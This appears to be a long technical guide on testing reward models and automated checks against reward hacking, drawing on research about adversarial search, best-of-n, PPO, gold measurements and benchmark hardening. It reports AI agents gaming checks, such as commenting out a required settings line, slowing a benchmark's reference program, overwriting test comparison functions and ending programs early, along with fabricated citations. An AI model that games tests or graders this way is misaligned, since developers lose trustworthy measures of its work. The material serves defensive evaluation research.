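With a Δ of 2, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million takes over once β falls below about 0.14. If the base probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, β has to fall below about 0.02. Even then, the exploit has to turn up during training first.

These barriers may not last. Developers can lower the penalty, train for longer or start from a more capable policy that has learned how the metric works. They may also use today's reward model to train future policies. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers did not foresee, so a tester's guess about what a future optimizer can reach deserves little confidence.

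An exploit that is hard to find may be easy to use once found. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained to trick KataGo, a superhuman Go-playing system, into serious blunders. The programs won more than 97% of their games without playing Go well. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. It still worked on versions of KataGo trained to resist it. However, the trick consisted of legal moves that a person can follow, so it is weak evidence that exploits made of scrambled text will spread in the same way.

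Exploits that ordinary training rarely produces can still help developers repair a metric, as Bukharin and colleagues found with Adv-RM.

### The exchange over FAR AI's post

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the AI safety research organization FAR AI argued that optimized systems will exploit their evaluators. Most proposals for making an AI system safe use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check it. Gleave's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a nontrivial task. A system trained to score well with a vulnerable helper can score higher by exploiting that helper than by doing the task.

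The post rates this risk by the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. The rating is high for training on a learned reward model, where an exploit directly raises the reward. It is low to medium for tools that only audit a model. But if developers stop or change training runs after bad audits often enough, they select for models that pass the audit, much as researchers overfit to a test set. Gleave calls the ratings subjective.

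Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a reward model doesn't have to withstand unlimited optimization. During RLHF, developers can keep collecting human judgments of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. If the policy finds an exploit, people mark it down and the updated reward model stops rewarding it. The reward model then only has to be accurate for outputs similar to the current policy's until the next batch of feedback arrives. Greenblatt argued that poor robustness mainly means training needs more human feedback. He expected this cost to fall as models improve and companies try to save money.

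Gleave accepted this for ordinary RLHF, but he thought the amount of extra feedback needed could be enormous. If each correction removed only one exploit instead of a whole class, the number of corrections might grow exponentially rather than linearly. He also doubted that people could supply feedback fast enough when training has to teach a policy a new skill, which takes many more steps than drawing out one it already has. And if an output is too complicated for people to judge, their feedback cannot correct the reward model. Greenblatt's argument also depends on people being able to judge outputs, because he assumes that the policy cannot fool them.

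How much optimization the search should apply depends on how often developers update the metric. Suppose one output in a million is an exploit and each training update doubles that share. After ten training updates, about one output in a thousand is an exploit, and reviewers who read 1,000 outputs have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. After twenty, nearly every output is an exploit. Reviewers would easily notice the problem by then, but they would have to undo behavior that the policy had already learned. To test a regularly updated metric, a tester can start the search from the current policy and apply as much optimization as the policy undergoes between metric updates.

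Greenblatt's answer does not apply to a metric that stays fixed while an optimizer works against it. It also applies less well to a filter meant to stop catastrophic outputs, where one failure may be too many. Greenblatt noted that such a filter would need a reward model that never gives a very bad output a decent score.

### Optimizers do not form one ladder

Optimizers don't have a fixed order of strength, so a metric that withstands one may still fail under another that seems weaker. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, combined reward models withstood best-of-n selection but not PPO, which fits a ranking with PPO as the stronger optimizer. However, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports a case where best-of-n did more damage than training.

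*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. One player gives a one-word clue intended to point to six good words and away from four bad ones. The other player is a fixed program that guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. An overseer estimates this score, and some overseers have deliberate flaws. The "negligent" overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates clues that resemble them.

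The researchers trained Llama-2 7B to give clues that score well with the overseer. In some runs, they added an incentive to score badly with a flawless reference overseer. This incentive leaves the reward unchanged when the two overseers agree, so the model gains from it only by exploiting a flaw. They also built a best-of-n "oracle", which draws random clues for each game and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table compares the trained models with the oracle at the setting where their true scores were closest on average.

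| Overseer | Trained model: overseer's score | Trained model: true score | Oracle: overseer's score | Oracle: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Negligent | 4.22 | 2.78 | 4.16 | 2.16 |
| Negligent, with incentive | 4.00 | 1.73 | 3.83 | 1.12 |

Against the negligent overseer, both optimizers reached almost the same overseer's score, but the oracle's true score was about 0.6 points lower. The researchers were unsure why, but suggest that the oracle could exploit noise in the program that measures word similarity. The oracle tries many clues in each game and can keep one that happens to benefit from this noise, whereas a trained model has to learn patterns that carry over to new games. The training runs had also not fully converged, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

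In these runs, the incentive lowered the true scores of both the oracle and the trained model by about one point, although the researchers describe the oracle as much more sensitive to it. When the clue-giver also had to list the words it was aiming for, the incentive lowered the oracle's true score by 1.07 points and the trained model's by only 0.35. That comparison is less even, though, because the oracle also got far more words past the overseer.

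The incentive can also expose a flaw that barely shows in the overseer's score. In the simpler version of the game, with an overseer that ignored only one bad word, a moderate incentive reduced the true score by about 0.65 points but the overseer's score by only about 0.05.

A metric can be ideal for one optimizer and work poorly for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can work worse than an inaccurate one in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the distances between them. If a bad, a fair and a good answer score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, best-of-n still picks the good one, but policy-gradient training barely changes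 the policy.

The relevant quantity is *reward variance*, or how far apart the metric's scores are on outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises it tenfold. They also show that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the gold score arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The inaccurate model works quickly because it scores one good answer far above all others, even though it ranks the rest wrongly. The proof of this comparison assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output.

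An experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was consistent with the theory. The researchers used another reward model as the gold measurement and made a perfectly accurate proxy by compressing its scores without changing their order. The gold score rose much more slowly with this proxy than with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. But training lasted only six epochs (passes through the training prompts). In longer training, the gold score levels off sooner with an imperfect proxy than with a perfect one, and may then fall.

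If a metric gives a policy's outputs similar scores, a short training run may show no overoptimization because the policy has hardly moved. The tester should check that the metric score rose substantially before treating the result as a pass. The test should also start from the policy that developers will actually train, since Razin and colleagues show that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy.

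### Predicting training from cheaper tests

Training a policy to test every reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for less demanding tests that predict the result. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model as the gold measurement for the other nine. For each pair, they measured how much gold score a policy gained by optimizing for the proxy, as a share of what it gained by optimizing for the gold model directly. They compared this share with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench.

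The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The researchers expected the difference because best-of-n is more stable and stays closer to the original policy. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still get quite different gold scores. Accuracy on math questions correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but at only 0.15 with PPO results.

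Which test answers were most useful also depended on the optimizer. The best predictor of best-of-n results was accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones, and for PPO it was accuracy at telling good answers from middling ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further toward highly rated answers, so errors among good answers matter more.

Measuring overoptimization directly may predict training results better than measuring accuracy does. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models on math problems, where a correct answer counts as good. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted curves to the proxy and gold scores. Their measure, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve, so γ is zero when the curves coincide. It accounted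 for more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO. In the study by Wen, Lou and colleagues, accuracy had a linear correlation of 0.64 with PPO results, which corresponds to about 41% of the variation, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

Measuring γ for one reward model required scoring more than 500,000 answers, 1,024 for each of 500 problems, so Kim and colleagues looked for smaller tests whose results would track γ. RewardBench's math questions compare a human-written solution with one wrong answer from GPT-4, and results on them explained only about 3% of the variation in γ for one policy. A test that compared a correct answer with nine wrong ones from various models explained 94%.

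However, the tests that tracked γ most closely were not the best predictors of training results. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ as a tool rather than as the goal of test design.

These studies support using best-of-n to compare reward models before ordinary training. But they report averages, which can hide rare exploits, and they don't show that best-of-n can predict what an attacker model or an agent would find.

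### Five properties of the expected optimizer

Since no single measure of strength orders all optimizers, a tester can describe the expected one by five properties and choose a search that matches or exceeds it on each:

- **Access:** whether it receives only verdicts, exact scores or the metric's gradients.
- **Budget:** how many queries and how much compute it can use, including repeated attempts.
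- **Allowed outputs:** whether it can submit any text, only readable replies, or whole models and datasets.
- **Distance from the base policy:** how improbable its outputs can be under the policy it starts from.
- **Knowledge of the metric:** what it knows about the metric's training data, instructions and past failures.

An attacker's knowledge of a system can matter more than how much searching it does. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an image-classifier defense, published at a leading security conference, that became more accurate when an attacker followed the gradient meant to increase its errors. Reversing the direction, a one-character change to the attack code, reduced accuracy under attack to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered images. A tester should not assume that keeping a metric secret will prevent an optimizer from gaining such knowledge, since, as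 Gleave notes, people have often attacked systems successfully without being able to inspect them.

If the future optimizer is unknown, the tester can give the search more queries, more access or looser output constraints than the optimizer is expected to have, changing one at a time and recording what each exploit required. An exploit found with 10,000 queries, using only the metric's scores and readable text, is a more immediate problem than one that required gradients and scrambled tokens. If developers later give an optimizer more access, they can use the record to identify which old exploits it could now find.

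The table describes three common uses of a metric.

| Property | Selecting outputs | Training reward | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Scores | Scores for every training output | Scores, often code and documentation |
| Budget | n queries per prompt | Many queries over a whole run | Many experiments and submissions |
| Allowed outputs | Base policy's replies | Policy's replies | Models, datasets or predictions |
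| Distance | At most n times base probability | Grows during training | No fixed limit |
| Knowledge | None | Learned from scores, or already in the policy | Can read about the metric and test it |

For a metric that selects outputs, best-of-n at the n used in deployment is a realistic test. The number of prompts also matters. Suppose a service draws 16 replies to each of 10 million prompts. If one reply in a million is an exploit with a top score, the service will send about 160 exploits to users. At one in ten billion, the expected number is 0.016, so searching for exploits rarer than that matters only if a single one would do great harm. This calculation fails if outsiders can write some of the candidate replies, as when they submit answers to a public benchmark. In that case, the tester should also search for exploits directly.

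A training reward needs a test in which small changes can build up. The tester can run ordinary training for longer than planned and with a weaker KL penalty. A separate attacker model should start from the same policy. If developers will use a KL penalty, the attacker should have one too, so that it looks for exploits the real policy could reach. The tester can then remove the penalty to measure how much the metric's safety depends on it. If the policy may understand the judge that evaluates it, the tester can also give the attacker the judge's instructions.

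An automated researcher isn't tied to a base policy, so a bound on KL divergence gives little assurance. The closest test is to give an equally capable agent the same tools, time and number of submissions, and ask it to find methods that score well but fail a separate measurement. The tester should repeat the search whenever a more capable model becomes available, or developers loosen the submission limits or give the agent access to more of the scoring code.

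## Checking a search against gold measurements and reading the result

To learn whether adversarial search finds exploits that milder tests miss, a tester has to give every search the same budget and check the results against a gold measurement.

### A matched-budget procedure

Suppose a team wants to test a reward model on 200 prompts.

1. The team fixes the metric, the pass mark, the gold floor and the prompts before it sees any results. Moving the pass mark afterwards could make almost any metric look safe.
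2. It sets one budget for every search, such as 200,000 metric queries, which lets best-of-n draw 1,000 outputs per prompt. Queries spent on tuning and on abandoned runs count toward the total. The team also records compute.
3. It runs best-of-n, ordinary training and an adversarial search, all starting from the same base policy.
4. It saves the output that each search would submit for every prompt after 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 queries. For best-of-n, these budgets correspond to n = 10, 100 and 1,000.
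5. It picks 50 prompts at random and sends the outputs for them to the gold measurement, in random order and without the name of the search. Some answers of known quality go into the same batch, to show how often the raters make mistakes.
6. It plots the average metric score and the average gold score against the budget, with a pair of curves for each search.

Searches can match on one measure of effort and differ greatly on another, so a report should state which measure the budgets match on. In their synthetic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues generated four attacks per prompt with Adv-RM and 50 with a baseline that replaced words with synonyms. The baseline made more attempts, but Adv-RM's attacker had trained for about 12 hours.

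The searches must never receive the gold scores, even to choose a setting or a checkpoint, because a gold measurement that guides a search becomes another metric for the search to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation in Rainbow Teaming, a project that used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a chat model reply unsafely. A second model judged which attacks had worked. It began to misclassify safe replies as unsafe, and the search then favored the prompts that caused these mistakes.

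A noisy gold curve often peaks in the middle by chance, which can look like overoptimization. Gui and colleagues therefore count a decline only if a 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the end lies entirely above zero, and they widen the interval because they chose the peak after seeing the data. In one test, an open reward model chose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 math problems without seeing the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at 4 answers and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points. When the researchers kept the usual chat layout and masked the question, the curve peaked at 96 answers and ended 0.8 points lower. The interval for that drop included zero (−0.7 to 2.3 points), so there may have been no decline.

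### How gold measurements fail

A larger language model is a convenient gold measurement, but it can share the metric's errors or be misled by the same text. Bukharin and colleagues had people and two language models judge the same kinds of attack. The table shows how often each confirmed that the response with the higher reward score was worse.

| Attack and target | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
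|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM on Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Adv-RM on Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Adv-RM on Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Synonym replacement on Skywork 27B | 20% | 56% | 2% |

A tester who relied on Llama 405B would have concluded that most attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B had failed. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the exploits may fool judges too. The judge and the target are both Llama models, so they may share weaknesses. The scoring rule may also have lowered the figure, because a language model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. DeepSeek-R1 erred in the other direction, confirming 56% of the synonym attacks on Skywork, nearly three times the human figure.

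Human raters can also share a metric's errors. If a reward model learned to favor long, confident answers from quick human comparisons, another panel working just as quickly may favor them too. Raters with more time, relevant expertise and access to sources are more independent of the metric, but they cost more. The procedure above produces 450 outputs to label, from three searches at three budgets with 50 prompts each. At six minutes per output, labeling them all once would take 45 hours and cost $6,750 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues pay their human researchers.

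Rule-based checks, such as software tests, cost almost nothing per output once written, and persuasive text doesn't affect them. But a rule often checks something slightly different from the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three AI models to pass the checks on 1,968 computer tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), although they could not see the checking code. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, report the same number of successful runs as the first paper (3,632) in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, but count 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, so the exact share is uncertain. In one of their examples, a check looked for a required line in a settings file, and the agent added the line as a comment, which the computer ignores.

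A tester can also wait for an outcome, such as whether a program fails in the months after its release. No one has to judge the output, so this measurement is the least likely to share the metric's errors. But the result may arrive too late to prevent harm, and other events can cause or hide a failure.

| Gold measurement | Cost | Independence from the metric | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
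| Human panel | High for every output | Good, unless the metric learned from similar raters | Misses errors that take time or expertise to find |
| Larger model | Low | Weak if the models share data or a model family | Accepts the same misleading text |
| Rule-based check | High to write, low to run | Good against persuasive text | Passes outputs that meet the rule but not its purpose |
| Delayed outcome | Long wait | Usually the best | Mixes the output's effects with other causes |

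A gold measurement can also change over time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a judge that checks claims on the live web can become less reliable. Labels from different months may then differ even if the outputs are equally good. Saving the sources the judge consulted would let a tester repeat the measurement.

Combining gold measurements can reduce the work. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every attempt, and people checked each reported exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. Zhong and colleagues had a language model classify 4,848 passing runs, then checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false alarms. Checking only the reported exploits can correct false alarms, but it can't find exploits that the model missed. The model classified about 1,200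 of Zhong and colleagues' runs as legitimate, and some of those may have been exploits. People should therefore also label a random sample of the outputs that the model classifies as good.

### Reading 50 labels

Suppose the team's searches give these results for the same 50 prompts at the full budget:

| Search | Exploits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 0 of 50 | 0% | up to about 6% |
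| Ordinary training | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| Adversarial search | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65% to 87% |

Fifty labels per search are enough to show that the adversarial search finds far more exploits than ordinary training, but too few to separate ordinary training from best-of-n, because a difference of four could easily be chance. If the raters wrongly rejected 8% of the answers known to be good, labeling errors alone could explain all four exploits from ordinary training, but not the 39 from the adversarial search.

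The 6% limit for best-of-n comes from the rule of three and applies only to best-of-1,000 outputs on similar prompts. With the same metric and number of queries, the adversarial search finds exploits for 78% of the prompts.

The interval for the adversarial search likewise describes only one trained attacker. A second training run with a different random seed might find other exploits or none. Trained attackers also tend to produce the same kind of exploit repeatedly, so the team should count the distinct kinds among the 39 exploits. One trick that works on most prompts is serious, but a developer may be able to fix it with a single change.

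### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose the team trains 20 attackers that each produce exploits half the time, and labels 50 outputs from each. By chance, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The highest of the 20 rates will be, on average, 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 13 points. If the team reported only the highest rate, it would report about 63% on average instead of 50%.

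Developers who choose among metrics face the same problem in reverse. If they test 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true exploit rate of 6%, any given version has about a 5% chance of showing no exploits in 50 labels, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 60%. The developers might release that version as the safe one, although it is no better than the rest.

The bias grows slowly with the number of runs. Each winning score in the study by Chen and colleagues was the highest from roughly 150 methods. If those methods were all equally good, the bias would be about 2.6 standard deviations. The bias is smaller when some methods are truly better than others, because the winner's high score then partly reflects a real advantage.

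The team can remove this bias by using the original labels to choose an attacker, then having raters label 50 new outputs from it and reporting only the new result. In the example with 20 equal attackers, the new rate would average 50%. The team should decide in advance how many new outputs to label, since collecting batches until one looks good would bring the bias back.

Fresh labels also matter when a tester combines several searches and counts a prompt as a failure if any of them finds an exploit. If ten searches each produce a good output for a prompt, and raters wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, the prompt has a 40% chance of counting as a failure. A second group of raters should check every suspected exploit before the tester counts it.

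### When a search finds nothing

A search may miss exploits because its settings were bad, because it stopped at a mediocre output, or because something such as a broken gradient or a strong KL penalty kept it from reaching them. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but supporting the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed.

Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to write faster programs for graphics processors. The checker calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. On two occasions, attackers that could read the checking code found a way to slow down the reference program, and one of them obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No attacker found this exploit in 49 attempts without the code. The exploit didn't require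 access to the code, but reading the code made it easier to find.

Zeng and colleagues measured how access to the checking code affected Claude Opus 5's ability to exploit 53 KernelBench tasks after automated repairs to the checks. The model made three attempts at each task. It never succeeded without the code, even with a guide to publicly known exploits. When it could read the code, 81.1% of its attempts succeeded. A tester who ran only the searches without code would have reported a perfect result for the checks.

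### Planted exploits

A tester can check whether a search works by planting exploits that it should find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, they replaced only the classifier's last layer, training the new one to give one label to the image and slightly changed copies of it, and another label to copies with the largest allowed change. The modified classifier was therefore certain to fail on some allowed version of the image. They then ran the original attack on these modified classifiers and counted how often it found a failure.

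The researchers tested the evaluations of 13 published defenses by planting failures and requiring each attack to find one for at least 95% of images. Eleven evaluations did not meet this threshold. In one, the attack succeeded on only 4% of images because its code let part of the classifier keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a failure for every image in the planted test. It also reduced the original defense's accuracy from a claimed 60% to at most 1%.

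Another defense used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack ignored it. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector passed the planted test and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. For defenses with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues also run an inverted test, in which the attack must find images that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

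Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack moved the classifier away from its predicted label rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted classifier made no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not reveal this fault. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four that failed it broke the defenses they targeted.

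Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with planted failures that are as hard to find as possible, then making them easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester next runs random sampling with about the same number of queries. If random sampling does nearly as well, the tester learns little about the attack's strength from the planted test.

A similar test should work for reward models. The tester could train a copy of the model to overrate answers that contain a particular false claim, then run the unchanged search on the copy. If best-of-n finds the claim as often as an attacker model does, the planted exploit is too easy to find. Testers of AI agents can plant exploits in the environment instead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds features such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a simple rule can detect when an agent opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal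 Bench* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Both aim to measure how often agents cheat, but their environments could also test how well a search finds exploits.

Planted exploits cover only weaknesses that a designer can think of and build. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that a model can fabricate a reference whenever someone asks it to support a claim, without a planted opportunity. A search that finds every planted phrase may still miss an error in reasoning. Passing the test therefore rules out some faults in the search, but a later search that finds no exploits is still not strong evidence that none exist.

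*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a check that needs no planted exploits. It defines six measurements of how a gradient attack progresses, and these can automatically detect six known kinds of fault. They apply only to gradient attacks, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues' test works with any attack.

### Longer searches and independent teams

Running a search for longer can show whether it stopped too early. If ten times the budget produces new kinds of exploit, the original null result was weak evidence. If the number of finds levels off, that is more reassuring, but a search with different methods might still discover others. *BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for biases in language-model judges, found more biases with each round until the total began to level off. The paper describes this as a sign that the search was exhausting the biases it could discover.

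An independent team is more likely than a longer run to search in a new way. The teams should begin without seeing each other's results, because shared results can lead them to the same few ideas. Testing against exploits found outside the team can help in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues used one AI model to find and repair weaknesses in two benchmarks, then gave a stronger model descriptions of exploits that other people and models had already reported. On KernelBench, the stronger model's success rate fell from 62% before the repairs to zero after them. On Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, it fell only from 50% to 39%, so the repairs had missed many weaknesses that were already public.

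### Retesting after a repair

A repair can block every known exploit but leave others open or create new ones. This is a particular risk with reward models, because retraining can change the score of any output. Old exploits are still worth testing after a repair, since the repair has failed if any of them still work. But blocking them all is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the developers built it around those exploits.

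Zeng and colleagues compared a single repair with repeated searching and repairing on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. For the single repair, an attacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task before a repairer fixed the checks. In the repeated version, the attacker searched again after every accepted fix, for up to 15 rounds. Before accepting a fix, the system reviewed it, tested it on known good solutions and had a model solve the task honestly. The attacker and the repairer both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then succeeded with each type of attack and with honest attempts.

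| Checks | Known exploits | New search without code | New search with code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Single repair | 15.4% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated repair | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repeated repair, fixes not validated | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

After repeated rounds of repair, known exploits almost never worked, but a new search with access to the checking code still succeeded in most attempts. Its success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, so the later rounds helped less. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which successes were exploits, and its errors could affect all the attack figures.

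In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in a software library for astronomy. The attacker first replaced the function that compared its answers with the correct ones. The repairer added a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the attacker invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The version repaired only once left the original comparison function open to tampering. Opus 5 broke this version in all three attempts but did not break the repeatedly repaired version in any.

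*P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing security flaws in software, also makes each new patch the next target. When the search stops, the paper claims only that no further attack turned up within the budget. *P2Patch* then evaluates the patch with separate tests not used in the repair. For a reward model, the equivalent is a new search at the full budget, with fresh gold labels and some exploits that the developers kept out of the retraining data.

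A retest should also include good outputs, because a repair can make a metric reject them. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, accepting fixes without validation lowered the success rate of attacks, but it also lowered that of honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. Retesting only saved solutions may miss this damage. In one task, a proposed fix accepted all 11 saved solutions but would have rejected a new, equally valid one. The system detected the problem only because a model solved the task again from scratch.
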